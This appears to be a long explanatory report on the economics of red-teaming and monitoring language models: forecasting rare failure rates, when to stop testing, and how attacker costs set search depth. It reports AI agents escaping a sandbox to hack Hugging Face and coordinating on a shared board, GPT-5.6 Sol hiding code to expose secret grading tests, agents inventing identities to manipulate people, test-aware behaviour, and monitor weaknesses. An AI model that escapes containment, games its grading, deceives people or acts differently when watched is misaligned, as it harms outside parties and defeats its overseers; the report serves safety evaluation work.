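Prompts that each rarely cause a failure can also make one likely when many of them are used. If 100,000 prompts each produce a failure once in 100,000 tries, using each of them once has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the share of prompts whose probability of eliciting a failure exceeds a chosen threshold.

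### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing power, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling answers and judging them. They used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce harmful output. They did this for two Claude models and the versions of those models before safety training.

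The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250.

The forecast was below the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that needs more work. A developer could allow for this by multiplying the forecast by a safety factor, which might have to be ten or more with errors this large.

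Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a threshold were better, off by a factor of about six or seven on average. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would work more than half the time. It also worked fairly well on a different kind of failure, in which a model's standing instructions lead it to choose options such as avoiding shutdown. However, those tests used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what an agent would do.

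The forecasts covered sets up to about a thousand times as large as the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion queries would extend the line a thousand times further than that, using a slope estimated from only ten points. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to such scales but have not tested it there.

### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive attacker

A developer can use the same forecasts to divide its search budget. Jones and colleagues compared two automated attackers, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assumed a Sonnet prompt costs 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku prompt. They had each model write 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast which would produce the most dangerous prompt if it got the whole budget.

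Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, using the forecast to choose between two attackers identified the better one 63% of the time. Always choosing the attacker that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the attackers' best prompts differed more than a hundredfold in elicitation probability, the forecast was right 79% of the time. The choice matters more in these cases, because choosing wrongly between similar attackers makes little difference.

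In one case, Sonnet wrote more dangerous prompts than Haiku and improved faster as the number of prompts grew. Haiku was still the better choice, as the forecast predicted, because the same money bought ten times as many of its prompts. A developer who compared the attackers prompt for prompt would have chosen Sonnet.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Measuring a small elicitation probability takes many samples. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more once both had answered each request 1,000 times.

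Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model fails. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often produces harmful answers, then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, and could measure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. It requires access to the model's parameters, which a developer has but a third-party evaluator often does not.

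A model's chance of complying with a harmful request can also depend heavily on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of complying was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous rewording. A tester who measured only the original would have concluded that the model was safe against this request.

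Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded prompts to forecast the worst of the remaining 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they divided the prompts at random, so most of the remaining prompts were new wordings of requests they had already measured. The result is therefore weaker evidence about untested kinds of requests.

### Stopping when a score is precise enough

Developers also repeat fixed tests many times to average out the randomness in a model's answers, and they usually choose the number of repetitions in advance. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a tool for deciding during the test whether more repetitions are worthwhile. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains how it works.

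As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the model's true score with 97% probability. It stops testing when the interval is narrower than a width the tester chose, such as five percentage points. It can also stop when further results barely narrow the interval. The tool applies these rules to each question and to the test as a whole, so it can stop repeating an easy question while continuing with one that gives mixed results.

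Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, with about 200 questions and ten repetitions of each. He ran every test in full and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, with an average of 81%, while changing the final score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The savings were largest for scores on a continuous scale. They were smaller for pass-or-fail results, which most red teaming produces, because each of those results carries less information.

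Stopping early is riskiest when successes, which in red teaming are failures of the model, are rare. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that one rare success may be what the test is meant to find. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a five-point target requires an actual interval narrower than one point. This range of success rates matters most for a well-defended model. But the lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%, so the main results do not show how well this safeguard works. Pilditch tested it separately.

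The intervals may also be too narrow. In one set of simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch warns that the intervals may also miss the true score too often when it is close to 0% or 100%.

### Precision about a known test

Even with the extra caution, a narrow interval near zero can leave a lot of risk. In a simplified calculation that treats all trials alike, a 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide after 70 trials without a failure, and less than one point wide after 350. A failure rate just under 1% would still be plausible at that point, and would produce nearly ten million failures in a billion queries. A developer that needs a much lower limit has to choose a much narrower target interval, which will eliminate most of the savings.

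More repetitions also cannot reveal a failure that the test does not cover. Suppose the vending machine's owner sends the agent 200 forged messages from a supposed manager, ten times each. The agent obeys 40 of the 2,000 messages, so the owner knows that this kind of attack works about 2% of the time. Hidden text on a supplier's web page might work every time, but the owner would not learn this from the test or from another 2,000 forged messages.

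For a developer with a fixed budget, the best use of optstop is probably to stop such repetitions early and run different attacks with the trials it saves. If it saved 81% of the trials here, the owner would have 1,620 left for attacks that are not on the list of forged messages.

### Searchers who adapt

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate assume that every attempt has the same chance of finding a given failure. This assumption is wrong when the searcher learns from earlier attempts. An attacker might make 3,000 unsuccessful attempts, discover a trick on the next one, and then succeed half the time. Before the discovery, the rule of three would have suggested a failure rate below 0.1%.

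Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL also learn during a search. In *STADS*, Böhme found that the estimates for AFL became more accurate as its campaigns went on, despite this learning. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimates of the risk were substantially too low. A tester who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might have to continue for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk reaches that level. Böhme and his colleagues developed estimators that account for learning in fuzzers, but a language model that revises its whole strategy after each answer can change far more abruptly than a fuzzer.

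A developer can avoid part of the problem by letting an automated attacker learn first, then freezing it and running it on a fresh set of independent attempts. If the frozen attacker fails in all 3,000 attempts, for example, the rule of three gives a valid upper limit on its success rate. The limit doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps learning after the model's release. Jones and colleagues also exclude attackers who adjust their prompts to the model, so their forecasts suit ordinary large-scale misuse better than a determined attack.

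### Users who are unlike testers

A failure rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that automated red teaming concentrates on prompts that cause failures, so it shows how a model can fail but not how often. To reach rare failures, their method, RareTrap, starts with a defined set of random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the final prompts represent one in 1,000 of the original set.

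RareTrap needed as few as 200 attempts to estimate how often models gave extremely long or repetitive answers. But its prompts are strings of word fragments chosen by a mathematical formula, and changing the formula changed the estimates substantially. Eshra and colleagues use the estimates to compare models under the same conditions and warn against treating them as how often such answers occur in real use.

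Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test models in conditions closer to real use. They work at OpenAI, so they could take past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and have a new model write the next reply. An automated judge then counts several kinds of misbehaviour, and the developer uses the rates as forecasts. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and checked the forecasts against what happened after release.

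When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation usually predicted the direction. In the categories where it could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the prompts were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed.

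The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

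Simulations based on past conversations can miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Past conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked. A developer therefore needs to run simulations to estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong, and to attack the model separately to look for what a hostile user could achieve.

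### Models that recognise a test

All of these estimates are too low if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. If it suppresses 99% of its failures during tests, 3,000 clean results would rule out only real failure rates above 10%, instead of above 0.1%. Adding more tests of the same kind would narrow the range, but the estimate would still be 100 times too low.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It identified 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, and misidentified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test when asked does not mean a model would notice one unprompted or behave differently. But in tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2's written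 reasoning referred to being in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Reusing real conversations removes many of these clues. In the simulations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. Agents are harder to test this way, because giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had no extra information, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. When the simulator could consult the original code, past tool responses and read-only copies of network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

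## What searching costs, and what catching failures after release costs instead

Once a developer has estimated what its search has missed, it needs to know what more searching would cost. Few cost figures are public. Most of them come from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities. Many are for capability tests or incident investigations rather than red teaming, but they still give a fair idea of which parts of a search are expensive.

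### Computing power and expert time

Running the models can cost more than employing the people who test them. In March 2026 somebody stole one of METR's access keys and used it to run public models for three weeks, usage worth about $600,000. METR (2026) says its staff missed the theft partly because their own evaluations involve so much usage. The models' developer had also given METR the usage for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft.

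The stolen usage came to $200,000 a week. The Decoder reports that METR valued skilled engineering work at $150 an hour in a separate study. At that rate, $200,000 would pay 33 people for a 40-hour week. METR's normal usage may be well below what the thief took, but if it were tiny by comparison, staff would probably have noticed the theft.

Long agent tasks are particularly expensive. In the study that used the $150 rate, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend. If one attempt at such a task costs $2,000, the 3,000 failure-free attempts needed as evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% would cost $6 million. If an attempt is a single prompt that costs a cent to run and judge, the same evidence costs $30. Stopping repetitive tests early reduces both costs, though by less when failures are rare.

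GPT-Red is at the top of the range, because training it used as much computing power as a whole stage of building a model. OpenAI can use GPT-Red on later models without repeating that training, for as long as it still finds failures in them.

Experts spend time interpreting test results as well as producing them. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release, the score depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the secret tests that would be used to grade it. Testers have to find such cases and decide how to score them, so each attempt takes more of their time when a model cheats more often.

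Some tests also need materials that testers have to buy. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. The information for a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. One AI company suggested that its model could instead look for new flaws on the open internet, which would cost the company less but would mean testing the model on strangers' systems.

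### What outside evaluators cost, and who pays

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. It tested the model's capabilities on five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. At $150 an hour, each person who worked on the test full-time would have cost $12,000.

Anthropic did not pay for this work. METR takes no funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model usage. Donors pay most of the other costs. A developer's own accounts would therefore include only part of the cost of such a test, and a developer that had to pay for all of it could expect a much larger bill.

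Running an evaluation organisation costs far more than paying for the hours spent on any one test, because its staff must also invent new tests as models improve. METR (2025) estimated in November that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. Even so, a statement quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the evaluations that companies and governments request.

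Giving outsiders access also creates security risks and expenses. In May 2026 hackers probed METR's systems, possibly in search of access to leading models. METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated, and has since hired a security lead and bought more help from consultants. Thieves can target any evaluator with access to an unreleased model, so using five small evaluators instead of one large one gives them more targets.

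### Days of delay

Outside testers told Axios that they were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often have to share one connection to the model and its usage cap, so they soon reach the cap and cannot finish large tests before launch.

A developer that wants to launch quickly can raise the cap on how much testers run at once instead of cutting the tests. Suppose the tests take ten days under the cap, and each day of delay costs the developer $1 million. If testers can run five times as much at once, they finish in two days and the developer saves $8 million. Total usage stays the same, but the developer has to make more computers available at short notice. This works best when attempts are independent, because an attacker that learns from each answer has to wait for one attempt to finish before planning the next. People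 also still need time to read the results.

Some evaluators want outside testing to happen during training, which would also reduce the delay before release. Early tests leave more time to fix failures, but further training can change the model, so the developer still needs a shorter round of tests on the final version.

### When testing itself does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

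The attack involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to a Hugging Face analysis reported by The Decoder. It also compromised login details on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

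METR investigated the HuggingFace hack with staff from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of their report, *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Each had its own task and was supposed to be working alone. Together they produced more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

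Another test also affected outsiders. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how agents in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people.

Testing can therefore add to expected harm as well as reduce it. If T(s) is the expected harm from spending *s* dollars on tests, the developer should minimise s + D(s) + H(s) + T(s), and the stopping condition becomes

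−H′(s) = 1 + D′(s) + T′(s)

Suppose each further $1 million of testing carries a 1% chance of an escape that would do $30 million of damage. That adds $300,000 of expected harm. Even if the testing doesn't delay the release, the next $1 million has to prevent at least $1.3 million of expected harm to be worth spending. If $100,000 of better isolation cut the chance of an escape to 0.1%, it would prevent $270,000 of expected harm, so the developer should buy the isolation before doing more testing. A search for rude jokes needs no such protection, because its *T* is close to zero.

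Investigating an incident is expensive too. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI and went back twice for more data and experiments. Model usage for the investigation reportedly cost about $400,000 over six days, and METR estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. At the six-day rate, two months would cost about $4 million, so the estimate must include more intensive work as well as more time. The volume of records helps explain the expense. Reading each of the 70,000 messages and files once, at one minute each, would take a person almost 1,200 hours and cost about $175,000 at $150 an hour.

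These are the costs of explaining a known incident from existing records, and a search before release could cost much more or much less. They still matter when deciding whether to leave failures for later, because a serious failure found after release may add the cost of an investigation to the costs of the damage and the repair.

The incident also contributed to OpenAI's decision to stop reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). The other reason was strong early results from an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and red-team its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but by late September it had also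 reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). If a day's delay costs $1 million, a two-week pause costs $14 million, 35 times the cost of the model usage in METR's six-day investigation.

### Leaving some failures for users to find

Users try far more prompts than testers can, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the attempts. But users or other people suffer the harm from a failure until the developer notices and repairs it.

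The table uses an invented assistant that answers questions and shops for its users, handling a million conversations a day. Each test attempt costs 10 cents, including the judging, and finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations takes 1,000 random attempts on average. After release, the developer notices the shopping failures once they have happened ten times and needs two more days to repair them. The table omits the cost of repairs because it is the same before and after release.

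| Failure | How often it happens | Cost of finding it in tests | Harm before repair if left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a $1 item that the user did not request | 1 in 1,000 conversations | $100 | About $2,000 |
| Places an unauthorised $100 order | 1 in 1 million | $100,000 | About $1,200 |
| Gives instructions that lead to a $1 billion attack | 1 in 1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion for the first case |

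The $1 item does the least harm of the three failures each time it happens, but it is still worth finding before release, because testers come across it almost at once and thousands of users would otherwise see it during the two days it takes to repair. The unauthorised order is a much better candidate for catching after release. Testers would need about a million attempts to find it, while a million users would reveal it within days and lose little, and refunds could undo most of the damage.

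Mild, reversible failures that happen often in a product with many users are therefore cheap to catch after release, but the very common ones are even cheaper to catch beforehand. The case for waiting is strongest for mild failures that are rare in tests but frequent enough among users to show up quickly. Faster repair makes waiting sensible for more failures. If the developer could fix the $1 item within an hour of noticing it, the harm would fall from about $2,000 to about $50, less than the cost of the tests.

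The developer pays for a search whether or not the failure exists. For the dangerous instructions, random testing would cost $100 million, and an attack would cause a loss of $1 billion. If the chance that the failure exists is only 5%, the expected loss from one attack is at most $50 million, so random testing costs too much. An automated attacker that is 100 times as likely to trigger the failure on each attempt, at the same price per attempt, would cut the cost to $1 million. Finding rare catastrophic failures at an acceptable price therefore requires testers who aim at them, rather than random tests or ordinary use.

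A developer that leaves failures for later is also relying on somebody to report them. A customer who gets an unauthorised $100 order has a reason to complain, but someone who gets working instructions for an attack has a strong reason not to, and the developer may learn of the failure only from the attack. To catch failures that the user wanted, the developer has to watch for them itself.

### Paying for monitoring

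In August 2026 OpenAI began running a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not charge customers for this.

A developer pays to search each new version of a model, but pays for monitoring as long as the system runs. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of work that uses $1 million of computing a day, it costs $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. But monitoring can catch types of failure that nobody thought to test for.

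Monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs is worth it if it prevents more than 20 cents of expected harm per dollar of computing it covers. Suppose an agent's task uses $100 of computing, so monitoring it costs $20, and the monitor stops half of all damage. If one task in 10,000 would do $1 million of damage, monitoring prevents an average of $50 of harm per task and is worth the cost. If only one task in 100,000 would, it prevents an average of $5 and isn't worth it. Monitoring only the riskiest work therefore makes economic sense, provided the developer can tell which work is risky.

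Monitors also have weaknesses, and finding them can be cheap. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At $150 an hour, the labour would have cost about $18,000 for the first and $36,000 for the second. Even if computing and staff support raised these costs fivefold, each exercise would have cost less than one day of monitoring in the $1-million-a-day example.

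How fast a monitor works matters as much as what it can recognise. The attack on Hugging Face took two and a half days, but OpenAI needed at least a week from the first problem to realise that its models were responsible. By then, a fix could prevent another attack but could no longer limit the first one. METR was also slow to notice that its key had been stolen, because heavy usage and frequent error messages were normal during evaluations and staff did not treat them as warnings. A monitor that raises the alarm after three weeks is good enough when the loss is $600,000 of credits that the developer had given away anyway, but not when an agent can attack other companies within hours.

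### Releasing to a few users first

Staged release lets a developer look for failures in real use while limiting how many people those failures can affect. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave trusted partners a preview of GPT-5.6 before wider release (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate*).

Suppose the developer of the shopping assistant first releases it to a tenth of its users for ten days, which produces a million conversations. The failure that adds a $1 item would appear about 1,000 times unless someone fixed it sooner. The unauthorised order would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Dangerous instructions that occur once in a billion conversations would have a 0.1% chance of appearing. By the rule of three, a million conversations can reliably reveal only failures that occur at a rate of at least three in a million.

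The first users may also behave differently from later ones. Trusted partners are less likely than criminals to ask for help with an attack, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence that the model won't be misused. A staged release is better at revealing unauthorised actions in ordinary work, because partners will run into those without trying. Its main drawback is that other users go without the model while they wait. If each user's access is worth 10 cents a day and 900,000 users wait ten days, the stage costs $900,000. That is too much to pay to catch a few unauthorised $100 orders, but it could be worth paying if those ten days might reveal a failure that would leak every customer's private files.

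During a staged release, a developer can offer bounties to encourage people to attack the model. The contest that produced 27 attack strategies paid about $1,500 in prizes per strategy, but bounties for severe failures may have to be much larger. Someone who can sell an unpublished software flaw for $50,000 has little financial reason to report it for $1,500.

### When a repair comes too late

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for all users at once, or switch it off. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy. The developer can publish a repaired version, but it can't monitor the old one or make people replace it.

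This can reverse the choice even for mild failures. In the example, the unauthorised order does about $1,200 of harm if the developer repairs it after 12 days. If the assistant were an open-weight model and nobody installed the repair, the failure would keep doing about $100 of harm a day, or nearly $110,000 over three years. Finding it before release for $100,000 would then be slightly cheaper. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore search longer than one that offers the same model only through its own servers.

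Some damage, such as handing out instructions for a poison, is permanent even when the model is easy to repair. A developer can cancel an order more easily than it can retrieve a customer's private files from strangers. For failures like these, the harm done by the first few cases matters most, because fast repair prevents only later ones. A single release of a dangerous pathogen could do more damage than all the later cases of a milder failure.

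A developer can also be wrong about which failures are reversible. One mistaken $100 order is easy to refund, but an attacker who learns how to trigger the failure could place 100,000 of them overnight. These would cost $10 million, and the estimate of 12 orders before repair would no longer apply. Before leaving a type of failure to be caught after release, a developer should check whether someone could profit from causing it on purpose.

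### Risk before the release date

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can now do significant harm before it is released, which weakens the case for concentrating the search in the last weeks before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model that pursues aims its developer did not intend could also run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.

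Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not enough to manage AI risk. Apollo has an interest in promoting Hobbhahn's argument because it wants to work inside AI companies as an evaluator, but the July incident is strong evidence for it.

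The argument is most convincing for agents that do damage on their own. Misuse by the public still begins mainly when the public gets access, so a search just before release remains useful for finding ways to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. But that search comes too late to prevent harm from the months when staff were already using the model. Suppose a model's failures are expected to cause $6 million of harm during internal use and $20 million after release, and a round of searching and repair removes half of whatever harm is still to come. The round prevents $13 million of expected harm if done before internal use starts, and $10 million if done just before release. The early round loses some of its advantage if further training changes the model so much that old failures return.

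Many dangers of internal use also depend on things that a test of the model alone cannot measure, such as what its agents have permission to do and how quickly staff respond to an alarm. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

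On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. If each of the four kept two people at the company full-time, at 2,000 hours a year and $150 an hour, their labour would cost $2.4 million a year. If each day of delay cost $1 million, postponing one release by three days would cost more, at $3 million.

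## How attackers' costs change the amount of search needed

Attackers also have to spend money searching for failures. An attacker who wants a profit has no reason to look for a failure that would cost more to find than it would earn. A developer can use this limit to decide how deep its own search should go.

### When an attack pays

The cost to break a model is the amount an attacker should expect to spend to get one success. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, the first success takes 1/*q* attempts on average, so the cost to break is *c*/*q*. At $0.05 per attempt, a failure that appears once in 10,000 attempts costs an average of $500 to find. The search is worthwhile only for an attacker who would gain more than $500 from the failure.

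Suppose a successful attack pays $10,000 and each attempt costs $0.05, for attacker and developer alike. To raise the expected cost of a successful attack to $10,000, the developer has to remove every failure that appears more often than once in 200,000 attempts. By the rule of three, about 600,000 comparable attempts, costing $30,000, give the developer a 95% chance of finding a failure that appears at that rate.

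The price of an attempt doesn't affect this total as long as both sides pay the same price. At half a cent per attempt, the attacker could afford ten times as many attempts, so the developer would also have to make ten times as many, which would still cost $30,000. Deterring an attacker through search alone therefore costs about three times the attacker's payoff.

Spending $30,000 on search to stop an attacker from gaining $10,000 makes sense only if the attack would do more than $30,000 of harm. Many attacks would, because victims can lose far more than attackers gain. A thief might sell a stolen customer list for $10,000 and leave the company with $500,000 in costs. When the harm is that large, the developer should search as thoroughly as the best-funded attacker who would profit. If breaking the model costs enough to deter that attacker, it also deters everyone with less to gain.

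### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It also assumes that the attacker works alone, uses the same methods as the developer at the same cost, wants only money and knows roughly what success will cost. An attacker who underestimates the cost will lose money on average but may still succeed. If the cost to break is $10,000, an attacker who gives up after spending $1,000 has about a 10% chance of success.

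Rare failures can also add up. Twenty failures that each appear once in a million attempts are all below the threshold, but an attacker who can use any of them will succeed about once in 50,000 attempts, at a cost of $2,500. The developer should therefore apply the threshold to the combined rate of all the failures that would earn the payoff. It should repair any it finds and keep searching until 600,000 attempts on the repaired model produce no such failure.

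### Attackers who share their finds

If 100 attackers could each make $10,000 from the same failure, the first to find it could sell it to the others, and it might be worth up to $1 million. To deter attackers from searching for it, the developer would have to remove failures as rare as one in 20 million attempts, which would cost about $3 million. If the finder gives the attack away, the finder still makes only $10,000, but the harm could be 100 times as great, so a deeper search by the developer is easier to justify.

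Attackers share jailbreaks on online forums. Drawing on their work in Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that jailbreaks written by hand circulate there much more widely than computer-optimised ones.

A crowd can also find a failure that no single member would pay to look for. If 1,000 users each make 200 attempts for fun, none of them spends more than $10. Together they make 200,000 attempts and have a 63% chance of finding a failure at the threshold.

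### Attackers with better methods

If an attacker's attempts cost the same as the developer's but are 100 times as likely to succeed, the attacker can profit from failures that the developer would see only once in 20 million attempts. Finding those failures would cost the developer $3 million with its own method and $30,000 with the attacker's, so the better method is worth almost $3 million to the developer. GPT-Red showed that training an attacker can make a large difference to what it finds.

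A weaker method can miss serious flaws completely. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* gave three other models the files containing six software flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview. The models identified the intended flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts, and all three missed the same three flaws every time. Each stage of an attempt had a 15-minute limit, whereas Anthropic had used many workers and repeated attempts, so a longer search might have found more.

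Attackers also gain better methods after a model's release. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months in cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The gap was smaller in more recent tests, although the institute warns that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly. A developer that expects to keep a model in service for a year should therefore test it against the strongest attacking model it can obtain, including its own unreleased models.

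### States and others who do not want money

An attacker who wants secrets, revenge or casualties may not weigh the cost against a financial payoff, but is still limited by a budget. Suppose a state is willing to spend $1 million on breaking one model. For its chance of success to be no more than 5%, the cost to break the model has to be at least about $20 million. A developer searching at the same price per attempt would have to spend about $58 million to show this.

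The developer has to spend so much more than the attacker because it must rule out every failure, while the attacker needs to find only one. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion about software. A developer facing such an attacker will usually gain more from limiting access, monitoring use or withholding the dangerous capability than from more of the same search.

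Individuals without much money are limited mainly by time and patience. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could turn the hours needed to defeat its safeguards into an estimate of risk. The developer first estimates how much harm people would do without the model, given how long it would take them and how much time they are willing to spend. It then estimates how much harm they would do with access to the safeguarded model, and subtracts the first estimate to get the risk that the model adds.

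Suppose 100 people would spend ten hours on a certain misuse, but only two of them would spend 200. Raising the time needed from ten hours to 200 would deter the other 98. But the two who remain may be the most capable, so the expected harm could fall by much less than 98%.

### What private access is worth

A developer can often search more cheaply than an attacker because it can switch off usage limits and examine the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues used such access to estimate failure rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. If similar methods cut the number of attempts tenfold without making each one more expensive, the $30,000 search would cost $3,000.

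The developer can also make the attacker's attempts more expensive. Suppose it closes an account after 100 suspicious attempts, and a new account costs the attacker $45. That adds $0.45 to the cost of each attempt, for a total of $0.50. To deter an attacker who stands to gain $10,000, the developer then has to remove only failures that appear more often than once in 20,000 attempts, which takes 60,000 test attempts and costs $3,000. Closing accounts saves $27,000 of searching, provided that the staff time and the honest customers locked out by mistake cost the developer less than that.

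A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most of these advantages. Attackers can then examine the parameters and make as many attempts as their computers allow, and they have no account that the developer could suspend.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

Repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. If a flaw would let an attacker do $1 million of damage, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker finds it, repairing it is worth $50,000. Rescorla argued that searching for software flaws had little long-term value, which makes sense if other people would rarely find the same flaws. Ozment (2005) replied with evidence that people rediscovered flaws often enough to make the search useful to society.

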